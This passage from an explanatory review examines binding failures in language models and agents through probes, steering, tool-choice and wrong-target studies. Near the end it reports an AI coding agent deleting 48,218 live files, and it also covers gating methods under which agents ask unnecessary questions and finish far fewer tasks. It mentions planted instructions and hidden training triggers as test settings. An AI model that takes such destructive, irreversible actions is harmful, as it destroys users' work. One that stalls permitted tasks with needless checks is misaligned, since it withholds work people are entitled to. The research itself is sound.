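Most of these probes read one answer at the end of the text. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to reconstruct all the facts a model had taken from a text. They tested Tulu-2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on texts that gave the country, job and favourite food of two people.

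Their method uses one probe for names and one for each type of attribute. If the probes find "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist", a further step has to determine who has which job. Feng and colleagues identified a set of directions, the binding subspace, in which the vectors of paired words are similar. For each attribute v, the method selects the name n with the highest similarity d:

n = argmax d(Z_i, Z_v), over all names i

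where Z_i and Z_v are the model's vectors at the name and at the attribute. The result is a list of propositions such as "Greg works as a nurse".

They trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. The score is the number of facts that appear in both the probes' list and the true list, divided by the number of distinct facts across the two lists. If the probes swapped the two people's jobs but got the other four facts right, they would score 4/8, or 0.5. The probes scored within 10% of what the model scored when asked directly.

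The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in three settings designed to make those answers unreliable: instructions planted in the text, a hidden trigger learned in training, and gender stereotypes. A model might represent Greg as the nurse but answer that Laura is. This is good evidence that a model can hold a correct pairing even when something misleads its output. It is weaker evidence about mistakes caused by long lists, because every text described only two people.

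The method is also limited to facts that fit its preset lists of names, countries, jobs and foods. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical discussion of how to read attitudes such as beliefs from a model, makes this objection to earlier probes for whole statements. It credits Feng and colleagues with partly overcoming the objection by assembling statements from their parts.

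### Does the model know what a probe can read?

A model may not "know" the right pairing just because a probe can decode it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) treated what a probe could decode as the model's knowledge, though their medical task does not specifically test binding. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), whereas a probe ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action.

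That subtraction mixes two measures. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly and the model 70%, a gap of 26 points. Part of the gap also came from how the model's answers were scored. The scoring searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the share of hazards counted as flagged rose from 45% to 73%.

The probe may also have relied on clues that have little to do with medical judgement. It already scored 96.4% at the earliest layer measured, where the model had done little processing, so the words alone may have been enough to separate the cases. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A classifier that detected only whether a physician wrote the text would score about 83% on the same ranking measure. The probe therefore shows that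 the cases are easy to separate, but not that the model recognised the danger.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of named concepts that a researcher can adjust.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adjusting hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
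| Adjusting random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting hazard features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering Qwen at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering Qwen at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The steering rows give results at the highest strength tested. The hazard features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into many features. Setting them changed no outputs, which Basu and colleagues attribute to later layers compensating. A fault in the intervention could also produce an effect of exactly zero. Ravulapalli and colleagues checked for such a fault in their own experiment by adding the right answer's direction just before the output. This repaired 99% to 100% of mistakes, which showed that their code worked.

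*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. Probes detected false statements better than chance in the larger models, but steering along the probes' directions did not correct the statements in any model. A probe can detect that a statement is false without encoding the true one, so steering along its direction may have had nothing to restore.

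Ravulapalli and colleagues respond that their own steering differed in that they chose a new direction for each question, selected the layer on separate data, and worked on a different task. They did not repeat the medical or factual experiments, so their success does not refute the failures in those experiments. The type of answer may also matter, because raising the score of one word is easier than changing a paragraph of medical advice, for which a single direction may be too crude.

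*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for such claims. A method should beat simple alternatives such as prompting or fine-tuning, work in realistic settings and leave other abilities intact. Steering pairings does not yet meet this standard. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested it on artificial lists with one-word answers, and they did not compare it with repeating the whole list, which requires no access to the model's vectors.

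Probes may be more useful for warning of errors than for repairing them. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the probe's answer differed from the model's. This score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the sign, the probe's confidence brought no clear gain. But a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers did almost as well as the signed score, and the 0.025 difference could be due to chance. An agent could use that spread to decide when to reread its list of files, if it has access to the model's answer probabilities.

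## Calling the wrong tool

An agent changes files, calendars and accounts by writing tool names, so a wrong name matters more than a wrong word in a test. Suppose a user asks an agent to put a draft in the archive, and the prompt lists the tools "archive_file" and "delete_file". If the agent calls "delete_file", the model may have misunderstood the request or misjudged what the tools do. The error is a binding failure only if the model paired the two names with the wrong functions, or chose the right function but retrieved the other tool's name.

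### From a list of tools to a call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, divide an agent's prompt into instructions about its role, a description of each tool, a template for the format of a call, and the user's request. The tool list for the two files might read:

archive_file(path): moves a file to the archive

delete_file(path): removes a file permanently

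To call either function, the model writes text in the agreed format, such as {"tool": "archive_file", "path": "draft.docx"}, and another program reads this text and runs the function. Some models begin every call with a special token, so their first token shows whether they will call a tool or answer in words. The tool's name comes next, followed by the arguments, which are the details the tool needs.

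Models tend to write arguments that fit the tool they have named, even when it is the wrong tool. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steered models towards tools that did not fit the request. When asked to translate "hello" into French, Gemma 3 4B called the music player with "hello" as the song. When asked to set an alarm for 7am and steered to the stock-price tool, it looked up Apple's share price. The models produced similar arguments when the researchers wrote the wrong name into the prompt instead of steering them. A wrong name can therefore lead to a complete, well-formed call, with no error that would make the other program reject it.

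Choosing a tool requires binding when its name is arbitrary. If two tools were called "tool_07" and "tool_12", only their descriptions in the tool list would show which one archives files. With a name like "archive_file", a model can match the word "archive" in the request to the same word in the name without using the description. Many real tool names fall between these extremes. Someone choosing between "update_record" and "update_entry" can tell roughly what both do from their names, but needs the descriptions to tell them apart.

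### Reading and switching the choice

Wu and colleagues looked for the choice of tool just before the model writes it. Their main prompt contained a list of 15 tools, a request, and the beginning of a call up to the quotation mark before the tool's name. For each tool, they took two requests that needed it, recorded the vector at this last token, and averaged the two. They call the average a tool vector. To read the choice for a new request, they looked for the tool vector whose direction was most similar to that of the request's own vector. To switch the choice from tool a to tool b, they added a multiple of the difference between the two tool vectors:

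h′ = h + 0.7 (v_b − v_a)

If h starts out close to v_a, the result is roughly 0.3 v_a + 0.7 v_b, which is closer to v_b than to v_a. The exact factor is not critical. In a test of different factors, half the calls had switched at values between 0.50 and 0.61, so the call changes roughly when the vector becomes closer to the new tool's.

Wu and colleagues tested eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on requests not used to build the vectors. Steering at the last layer switched the call to the intended tool for 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools, depending on the model. Without steering, the models named the intended tool for at most 1% of the pairs.

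Many of the misses occur because an edit at the last layer changes only the first token that the model writes, and four of the 15 tools have names beginning with "get". Steering a weather request from "get_weather" towards "get_news" raises the score of "get", which the model would have written anyway, and it then completes the name as "get_weather". The edit can switch the model to each of the eleven other tools from any of the 14 alternatives, which makes 154 pairs. It can also switch the model from each of those eleven to one of the "get" tools, for a total of 165 pairs. The models switched in 72% to 99% of these.

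Steering at the last layer could therefore work merely by making a tool's name more likely, which would show nothing about how the model chooses a tool. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared the tool direction with a direction that only raises the score of the intended name's first token. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs each direction switched in three models.

| Model | Tool direction, middle layer | Name direction, middle layer | Tool direction, last layer | Name direction, last layer |
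|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92 | 2 | 119 | 136 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 125 | 45 | 150 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 6 | 125 | 159 |

Raising the name's score works better than the tool direction at the last layer, but the tool direction works much better in the middle layers. It must therefore contain something that later layers convert into a name. Wu and colleagues picked the middle layers because the difference was largest there, but the tool direction also worked better at those layers on other requests. When they removed the parts of the direction that point towards any of the 15 names, 92% to 100% of the switches remained in the middle layers and almost none remained at the last.

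### A tool or just a topic?

The vectors might represent what the user is asking about instead of which tool the model has chosen. Wu and colleagues checked this with a small text encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. Given only the request, the encoder identified the right tool 81% of the time on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of requests paired with lists of functions. The language models' tool vectors scored 53% to 82%. On a benchmark where each request came with ten similar tools, the encoder scored 75%, and the vectors from three language models scored 43% to 77%.

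This control makes the reading results much weaker evidence. If the request alone is enough to predict the tool, decoding the tool from a model's vector does not show that the model has used the list. Steering is better evidence because it changes the call. But adding "this request is about music" to a request about the weather could also make a model call the music player, because later layers would still match the topic to the most suitable tool name.

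Another experiment shows that the list of tools does matter. Wu and colleagues kept the request the same but deleted the tool it needed. Three models then chose a different listed tool in 35 of 45 cases. The last-layer vector recorded after the deletion correctly predicted the replacement in 22 of those 35 cases, compared with 7 for the vector recorded before it. Since the request was identical, the vector must also reflect which tools are available. In the middle layers, the figures were 16 and 8, so the evidence is weaker at the stage before the model has turned its choice into a name.

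Tools with similar purposes are a harder test because the topic doesn't distinguish them. Steering never switched "send_email" to "send_message" in any of the three models. Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to tool vectors that are nearly parallel. But these two names also start with the same word, so an edit to the first token cannot distinguish them. For "get_weather" and "fetch_weather", which mean the same but start differently, steering succeeded in two of four trials in each model. The benchmark with ten similar tools gives clearer evidence that similarity itself makes steering harder. Steering switched 47% to 57% of calls in the one-third of pairs whose vectors were most similar, and 67% to 84% in the one-third whose vectors were least similar.

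A call is also more likely to be wrong when the request's vector is almost equally close to two tool vectors. Ranking calls by this difference in closeness separated wrong calls from right ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This beat the model's confidence in the first token in three of the four models, but was no better than comparing the probabilities of the tools' full names, which takes longer to compute. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the estimates are rough. For Gemma 3 4B, holding back the 30% of calls with the smallest differences would have caught 15 of its 20 errors.

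Two overlapping tools or an unclear request would each produce a small gap, so the gap alone does not identify the problem. Replacing the model's choice with the tool whose vector was nearest did not reliably help. In simulated conversations with airline customers, it changed the success rates of five models by −30 to +5 percentage points, and with only 20 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant.

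### Giving tools arbitrary names

Renaming the tools is a more direct test of binding. Wu and colleagues replaced the 15 names with "tool_00" to "tool_14" and kept the descriptions and parameters. Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B still chose the right tool every time. Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80%, and its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, fell from 73% to 47%. At least two fairly small models can therefore match 15 arbitrary names to their descriptions, while Gemma evidently relied partly on meaningful names. Random codes would be a stricter test, because if the numbers followed the order of the list, a model could also have worked out the right name from the tool's position.

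Steering almost never worked with these names, switching at most 2 of 210 pairs in seven models, compared with 187 to 209 when the list had readable names and descriptions. This is weak evidence about binding, because the new names all begin with "tool" and the edit affects only the first token.

In another variant, Wu and colleagues shuffled the readable names, so that the function for checking the weather might appear as "translate". In five of the seven models, the steering direction followed the name printed in the list rather than the name that would normally describe the function. Only the list connects "translate" with the weather, so these five models seem to have formed the new pairing. The other two may have relied on what the names normally mean. An agent using a model that does this could call the wrong tool if a developer reused an old name for a new function.

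A third test used 14 airline tools and real conversations. Wu and colleagues renamed the tools "act_A" to "act_N", then reassigned those names among the tools. Probes trained on one assignment identified the tool equally well under the other, with 57% to 89% accuracy depending on the model. The probed vectors therefore contain information about the tool that does not depend on its name. But a probe that detected only what the customer wanted would transfer just as well, as the text encoder's success suggests. The researchers also replayed existing conversations, so the test does not show whether the models would have written the right new name.

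Argument names are symbols too. When Wu and colleagues added the name of a tool unsuited to the request to the prompt, Gemma 3 4B used that tool's listed argument names in 70% of cases. When they replaced those names with "p1", "p2" and so on, the model used the listed names in only 10%. The rate fell from 27% to 0% in Qwen 3 4B and from 53% to 30% in Llama 3.1 8B. The models may have fallen back on familiar argument names, much as some models first gave probability to A, B, C and D when the options were labelled with other letters.

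A stronger test would swap the descriptions of two arbitrarily named tools and change nothing else. Suppose "kelp" archives files and "moss" deletes them. When asked to archive a file, a model that binds names to descriptions should call "kelp" before the swap and "moss" after it. If it keeps calling "kelp", it is relying on the name or its place in the list. The names should begin with different tokens, so that steering can separate them, and the order of the tools should vary.

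Comparing arbitrary tool names with readable ones would also help explain an agent's mistakes. If the agent confuses archiving with deleting only when the names are arbitrary, it probably has trouble linking names to functions. If it confuses them equally often under both kinds of names, it more likely misunderstands the request or the descriptions. Researchers could then locate the fault by probing the failed runs separately for the function and the name, as Wong and colleagues did for an option's position and letter.

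### Attending to the right tool and naming another

In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) argues that models often find the right tool but fail to name it. Chen gave 300 BFCL requests to each of three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, calculated how likely each model was to write each tool's name, and counted the most likely name as its choice. The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of 900 cases. In 80% of these, the last token of the prompt attended most to the right tool's definition, compared with 21% expected by chance. The wrongly chosen tool received more attention than the right one in only 10%.

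This rules out that the models overlooked the right tool, but it does not show that they had chosen it. A definition's attention is the total over all its words, so a long definition can receive more. A model may also attend to a definition because it shares words with the request, and then rate another tool as more suitable.

Chen's main argument for a readout failure comes from trying to repair the same 198 errors.

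| Change | Wrong choices repaired | Right choices broken |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moving the right tool to the top of the list | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Listing the right tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Raising the score of the right name | 59.1% | 0% |
| Steering the residual stream towards the right tool | 90.9% | 1.9% |
| Raising attention to the right tool's definition | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| Raising attention to the definition without the name | 43.9% | 38.7% |

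Chen reports that prompt edits achieved at most 23% recovery, while interventions inside the model that targeted the right tool's name or whole definition achieved 59% to 91%. Chen concludes that the tool list was adequate and that the error arose when the model turned its internal state into a name.

The comparison cannot establish this, because every intervention used the right answer. Raising the score of the right name would repair an error whatever its cause, even if the model had not identified the right tool. The attention boost is also very strong. It adds 8 to the match score of every token in the definition, which multiplies its weight before normalisation by e^8, or about 3,000. A definition that would have received 1% of a head's attention receives about 97%. In a separate experiment, Chen applied such a boost to a wrong tool, and the probability of the right one fell to about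 2%. Because the boost can impose almost any choice, a successful repair does not show whether the model had already identified the right tool.

Chen also points out that steering and the attention boost repaired largely the same errors, but this overlap adds little evidence of a common cause. The number of errors that both repaired was 0.87 of the number that at least one repaired. Because each method repaired about 91% of the errors, the expected ratio would be about 0.83 even if their successes were unrelated.

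The boost that left out the tool's name tests whether the model needs more than a push towards copying that name. It repaired about 87 errors but broke about 272 correct choices, and overall accuracy dropped from 78% to 57%. The description can evidently influence the choice without the name. The damage may have occurred because the boost drew attention away from the names, one of which the model still had to copy. Whatever the cause, this much damage makes the result poor evidence that the model had already encoded the right choice and only needed to output it.

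A method that did not use the right answer gives better evidence that attention can identify the right tool when the scoring of names does not. When a model's two most likely tool names had similar probabilities, Chen took its three most likely tools and picked the one that received the most attention. The method corrected 128 errors and introduced 21, raising accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%. On a second benchmark, Seal-Tools, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 90.7%.

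Much of this gap may come from the scoring method. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool 93% of the time, which leaves about 64 errors in 900 cases. So in at least 134 of the 198 errors, the model would normally have named the right tool. Chen also found that forcing a name in this format made whole calls less accurate, even when the name was right. When Chen instead added the tool picked by attention to the prompt as a hint and let the models write freely, fully correct calls rose from 57.2% to 59.0%, which could be due to chance. In a scripted, multi-step airline task, choosing the tool by attention lowered accuracy by 27 points.

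Some of the errors Chen reports may well be readout failures, but the experiments do not show how many. The evidence would be stronger if Chen analysed only errors the models make when writing freely, and first checked that a probe could decode the right function in those runs.

### Leaving one mistake for another

Stopping a mistake may not produce the right action. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied this in a different choice, between calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. They trained a classifier to recognise internal states that tend to precede a particular mistake, such as calling a tool when the model should decline, and added a steering vector only when the classifier detected such a state.

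In Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier flagged 200 wrong decisions. Steering changed 153 of them, correcting 107 and replacing the other 46 with different errors. The classifier also flagged 93 correct decisions, and steering made 52 of those wrong, so the net gain was 55 correct decisions.

Li and Li illustrate the problem with three requests about flights. Each time, steering made the model ask for more information instead of calling the flight tool. Asking was right for one request, because the user had left out the departure point. For another, no available tool could answer the question, so the model should have declined. Asking was also a mistake for the third, because the user had given every detail and the original call had been correct.

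Steering worked better in Qwen3-8B. It changed 52 wrong decisions, correcting 38 and turning 14 into other mistakes. The classifier fired on only six correct decisions, and steering broke none of them. Of the three models, only Qwen3-8B met all the standards Li and Li had set in advance. None of 59 random vectors matched the steering vector in any of the three. In an earlier test of Mistral-7B, random vectors brought a larger average gain (29 decisions) than the intended vector (12).

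Steering a model toward a different tool can change the first word of the name it writes without producing the right full name. When Wu and colleagues expanded the list to 150 tools, steering nearly always produced the first word of the intended name, but in three models the full name was right only 20% to 25% of the time. In at least 90% of the misses, the model began with the right word but completed a different name. If someone steered an agent from "delete_file" to "archive_file", and the list also contained "archive_account", the agent could archive the account instead of the file.

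### Deciding whether to call a tool at all

Before choosing a tool, a model has to decide whether to call one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared this decision with what each model could do alone. They had four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model was wrong at least once. Then they gave the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The models called a tool unnecessarily or failed to call a necessary one in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

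Their counts for arithmetic show how often each model used the calculator when it did and did not need it.

| Model | Called when necessary | Called when unnecessary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% |

The smallest model used the calculator less often for problems it could not reliably solve than for those it could. Skipping a needed calculation is more serious than doing an unnecessary one, because it may leave the answer wrong rather than just waste a little time.

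Probes could often decode from the models' vectors whether a tool was necessary, though less well for factual questions than for arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues report that most mismatches arise between recognising the need and making the call, which they describe as a gap between knowing and doing. But a probe could succeed by detecting that a problem contains long numbers, even if the model has not concluded that it needs help. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained similar probes on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They note that removing features from the probe's input shows what the probe relies on, not what causes the model to call a tool.

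Gong and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that influences whether it calls a tool. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the first verb led to a tool call and the second to an answer in words. In Qwen3-8B, they took the activations at the last token in layer 24, subtracted those for the "discuss" request from those for the "write" request, and averaged the differences over all the pairs. Adding this average to the activations for the "discuss" requests produced a tool call every time, and subtracting it from those for the "write" requests prevented every call.

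The same direction worked for web searches, database queries and emails after its length was adjusted. It also worked, less reliably, in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. There it caused a call in 70.0% of the cases where the model would have answered in words, and prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of the decisions. Since one direction affects calls to such different tools, it seems to control whether the model calls a tool, not which tool it names.

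In Qwen3-8B, the format template alone made a tool call almost certain for any coding request, and removing it nearly eliminated calls. Adding the tool descriptions made the decision to call depend on the wording of the request. With the full prompt, the probability of a call averaged 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for requests to analyse something. Gong and colleagues conclude that words like "discuss" suppress a tendency to call that the prompt has already created.

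A model can omit a needed call or make an unnecessary one without confusing two tools. If the user asks the agent to archive the draft and it only explains how, it may still have paired every name with the right function. But a mistaken decision to make a call can look like a wrong choice of tool. If "archive_file" is missing from the list and the model has already begun a call, it has to name something else. When Wu and colleagues deleted the tool that a request needed and used a prompt that had already opened the call, the models named another listed tool in most cases. An agent that calls "delete_file" under these conditions has not mixed up two names, because the tool it needed was not on the list.

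## Using the right tool on the wrong person, file or record

An agent can also call the correct tool and give it the wrong target. Asked to email Alex, it uses the email tool, as it should, but writes to a different Alex. Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, define this error by scoring the tool and the target separately. If t is the tool the agent used, ê is the target it chose, and t* and e* are the correct ones, then an "entity binding failure" occurs when

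t = t* and ê ≠ e*

This definition covers only what the agent did. It applies both to an agent that confused two people and to one that could not have known which person the user meant, so "binding" has a broader meaning here than in the definitions applied to the two files.

### Where the wrong targets came from

Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks about emails, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. Each task came with tools and several possible targets, described by details such as owners and dates. They ran every task on two Amazon Nova models, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, using six methods, for 1,800 runs in total. They don't give the versions of the two Claude models or say where any of the models ran, so their results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

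Four of the methods required the agent to act. One gave it the request and the data directly, two first shortened the list of tools, and one retrieved likely targets for it. The agents never used the wrong tool, but with these four methods they acted on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. Retrieving likely targets did not change the overall rate of 26%.

We can calculate the number of tasks of each kind from the published error rates. The direct method's errors break down as follows.

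| Kind of task | Tasks | Runs with a wrong target |
|---|---:|---:|
| The right target depends on time, such as one event among several | 8 | 40 of 40 |
| Several targets fit and nothing decides between them | 5 | 25 of 25 |
| Two targets share a name, or a name recurs in several systems | 13 | 13 of 65 |
| All other tasks | 34 | 0 of 170 |

The agents could not have succeeded at the five truly ambiguous tasks, because the right response was to ask and the method did not allow questions. Excluding those tasks, the direct method was wrong in 53 of 275 runs (19%).

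About half of the errors came from the eight tasks that depended on time, and all five models failed all eight. Interference between similar items should cause occasional errors, and probably more in weaker models, so a unanimous failure suggests a shared cause, such as the wording of the requests. Typically, the agent rescheduled an internal "launch sync" when the user meant a different launch event, and a person could plausibly have made the same choice.

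The tasks without errors are also evidence against widespread binding failures. They included near-duplicate records, customers with similar accounts, and documents with several versions, which should have caused the most interference.

That leaves the 13 wrong runs with shared or recurring names, about a sixth of the total, as the best candidates for binding failures. Even these may have a simpler cause, because the error rate was exactly 20% for both kinds of name and under all four methods. This would happen if one of the five models failed every such task and the others failed none.

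### Two people called Alex

Suppose the address book lists Alex Chen from the launch team and Alex Kumar from customer success, and the user writes only "email Alex". An agent that picks Kumar may have matched both people to their teams correctly. This is a reference failure because the request doesn't specify which Alex the user means, and the agent guessed instead of asking.

"Email Alex about the launch" more likely refers to Alex Chen, who is on the launch team, but it could refer to Alex Kumar, who might have to tell customers about the launch. "Email the Alex on the launch team" can only refer to Chen. If the agent gets this second request and still emails Kumar, even though the address book is correct, then ambiguity and missing knowledge don't explain the error. A binding failure is then much more plausible, although a readout failure could produce the same email.

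Swapping the two teams in the address book, like swapping the descriptions of two tools, would help narrow down the cause of the error. If the agent still writes to Kumar, who is now on the launch team, it probably favours that name or that place in the list. If it switches to Chen, it is using the teams but consistently matching them to the wrong people.

The agent also has to bind each person to an email address or record number. It could choose Chen as the recipient and then write Kumar's address. Someone reading the log might notice the error if the agent had first written "I'll email Alex Chen".

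In the study, whenever the agent picked a wrong target from the supplied data, it picked another item from the same context. This is only weak evidence of swap errors, because the agent had little else to choose from.

### Asking before acting

The two remaining methods put a gate between the agent's choice and the action. Each tool has a list of targets that it needs. The email tool, for instance, requires a person as the recipient and can also take a document as an attachment. This requirement alone would not stop an email to the wrong Alex, because both are people. The gate therefore also compares the candidates. If s₁ is the score of the best match and s₂ that of the second best, the agent may act only if

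s₁ > τ and s₁ − s₂ > δ

where τ is the minimum score and δ the minimum lead. With τ at 0.7 and δ at 0.2, scores of 0.85 for Chen and 0.80 for Kumar would lead to a question, since the lead is only 0.05. Scores of 0.90 and 0.30 would let the email go. These numbers only illustrate the rule, because Babu and Indukuri did not calibrate any scores. They implemented the gate through prompts that told the model to compare the candidates. One version also made the model record its evidence for each target.

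Neither version of the gate acted on a wrong target in any of its 300 runs, but both completed far fewer tasks than the direct method. The direct method completed 74% of tasks correctly, the basic gate 31.7%, and the version that recorded evidence 26%. The basic gate prevented 78 wrong actions but completed 127 fewer tasks correctly.

Babu and Indukuri report that the gates never asked unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible target from the start. The basic gate held back in 205 runs, and only 25 of those involved a truly ambiguous request. In the other 180, the available information was supposed to identify the target. An agent that asked every time would also have made no wrong-target errors, so the absence of such errors means little without the number of completed tasks.

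The comparison also favours the gates because the other methods were not allowed to ask. Testing a version of the direct method that could ask would show how much the gate itself adds. But models may not make good use of that option. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,749 examples with 906 tools and found that all of them except Claude struggled to recognise missing tools or information. Letting the models get help from a person improved their results on underspecified requests but did little when a complex tool was broken.

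This kind of gate detects uncertainty, so it can miss a wrong pairing when the model is confident. If the model has wrongly matched the launch team to Kumar, it might score Kumar at 0.90 and Chen at 0.30, and the gate would let the email go to Kumar. A gate is therefore best suited to ambiguous requests. Applying it only to actions that are hard to undo would reduce the overhead. Babu and Indukuri rank actions by risk, from reading a document to deleting one, and suggest lighter checks for reading.

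### Changing targets partway through a job

A better test of binding first confirms that the agent has found the right target, then checks whether it continues to act on that target. Babu and Indukuri (2026) did this with 200 multi-step tasks in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*. In one task, the calendar contains four events called "Weekly Sync". The user asks for the customer-facing one, then tells the agent to reschedule "that meeting" and finally to cancel "it".

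They ran eight models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies, and published the exact version of each. The models ranged from Amazon Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.5. At every step, the prompt repeated the earlier instructions and the record numbers the agent had used. It also included a rule that words like "it" meant the target the agent had already identified.

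In 18% of the jobs where the agents' first action had the right target, they later acted on a wrong one. Babu and Indukuri call this drift. The prompt contained the right record number, and the instructions explained what "it" referred to, so missing knowledge and ambiguity in the request are unlikely to explain these errors. They are better evidence of binding failures than the errors in the 60 single-step tasks. But they could also be readout failures, or the agents might have reinterpreted the request when a similar record came up. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the study's results.

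In the 128 runs with at least three actions, the error rate was 3% for the first two actions and 28% for the third. The models may have been forgetting, but the third action may also have been harder. In a published example with three scored actions, the agent adds a note to an account, changes its renewal date and then emails the account's owner, whom it must first look up. If many of the jobs had this form, part of the rise would come from the difficulty of finding a new target. If each of the eight models did each job once, the 128 runs would also cover only 16 different jobs, so the sample would be smaller than it appears.

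#### Keeping the first target or checking it again

A lock saves the first target and makes later steps use it. In these tests, it eliminated drift. To find out what happens when the first target is wrong, Babu and Indukuri inserted a false record into the history that the agent had already identified the wrong target, such as the account Northwind Labs when the user had asked for Northwind Global. They did this in 1,280 runs for each method in the table, with 160 jobs on each of the eight models.

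| Method | Wrong actions | Jobs completed correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| No safeguard | 907 | 29.2% |
| Lock | 2,746 | 0% |
| Second check by the same model | 261 | 26.5% |
| Second check by Nova Micro | 189 | 25.2% |

Without a safeguard that locked the target, the agents often noticed the false record and recovered. Claude Opus 4.5 made 52 wrong actions without the lock and 442 with it. Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that the increase was partly inevitable because the lock preserves whatever target it receives, so the informative result is the size of the increase.

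The number of wrong actions overstates the number of mistakes in binding. If the agent mistakes Northwind Labs for the right account, it will add the note and change the renewal date there, and email Sam, who owns that account, instead of Dana, who owns the right one. All three actions follow from one mistake, and the agent may have handled every later pairing correctly. In jobs of this type, the lock raised the number of wrong actions from 61 to 1,011.

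For the second check, a model received only the user's original description and the list of candidates, without the history that contained the false record. If it chose a different target from the agent, its choice replaced the agent's. Even Nova Micro, the smallest of the Amazon models, was good at this, which suggests that the original descriptions were usually clear enough to identify the target. However, the number of steps at which the agent asked unnecessary questions rose from 743 to 2,056, though asking may be reasonable when the history contradicts the request.

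Both studies used short artificial records, and the published examples of record IDs contain readable names, such as "acct_northwind_labs". An agent can match these IDs to the request by their words alone, as it can with readable tool names. A stricter test would call the two accounts "acct_4471" and "acct_4417".

#### Wrong values when the right one was available

Other benchmarks rarely separate errors in a way that identifies a wrong pairing. Soni's *ToolFailBench* comes closest, with 1,000 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. When a task needs a tool, the tool returns a value that a model would be unlikely to guess. The benchmark then distinguishes between models that skipped the tool, invented its output, or called it but ignored the result.

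When a model ignores the result, the right value is in its context, so missing knowledge cannot be the cause. But the category does not identify the source of the wrong value. The price of another house on the same list would suggest a swap, while a typical price for the area would suggest that the model relied on what it learned in training. An error analysis useful for studying binding would have to record, for each wrong argument, whether the right value was in the prompt and whether the wrong one belonged to something else there.

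### The 48,000 files behind a link

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* notes that the developer later removed the post, so the public evidence is one person's account and the articles based on it.

The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, most of the work went well until the agent had to rebuild a testing environment containing junctions, Windows folders that point to other locations on the disk. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, so its deletion also removed the live files they pointed to. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository,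 which stores earlier versions of the files, so the developer could not restore them from it.

A junction is a pointer to another folder. Removing the junction leaves the files untouched, but deleting everything "inside" it follows the pointer and destroys the originals. According to SC Media UK, the agent took the path to mean a folder in the test environment, when it led to the live project. The model could have held this false belief about the environment without confusing two folders.

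*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, instead attributes the loss to a cleanup script that the agent wrote, which failed to detect certain links. If so, the model may have represented the links in the environment but written a faulty check for them. That would be a programming error, and the model's record of what each folder contained could have been correct throughout.

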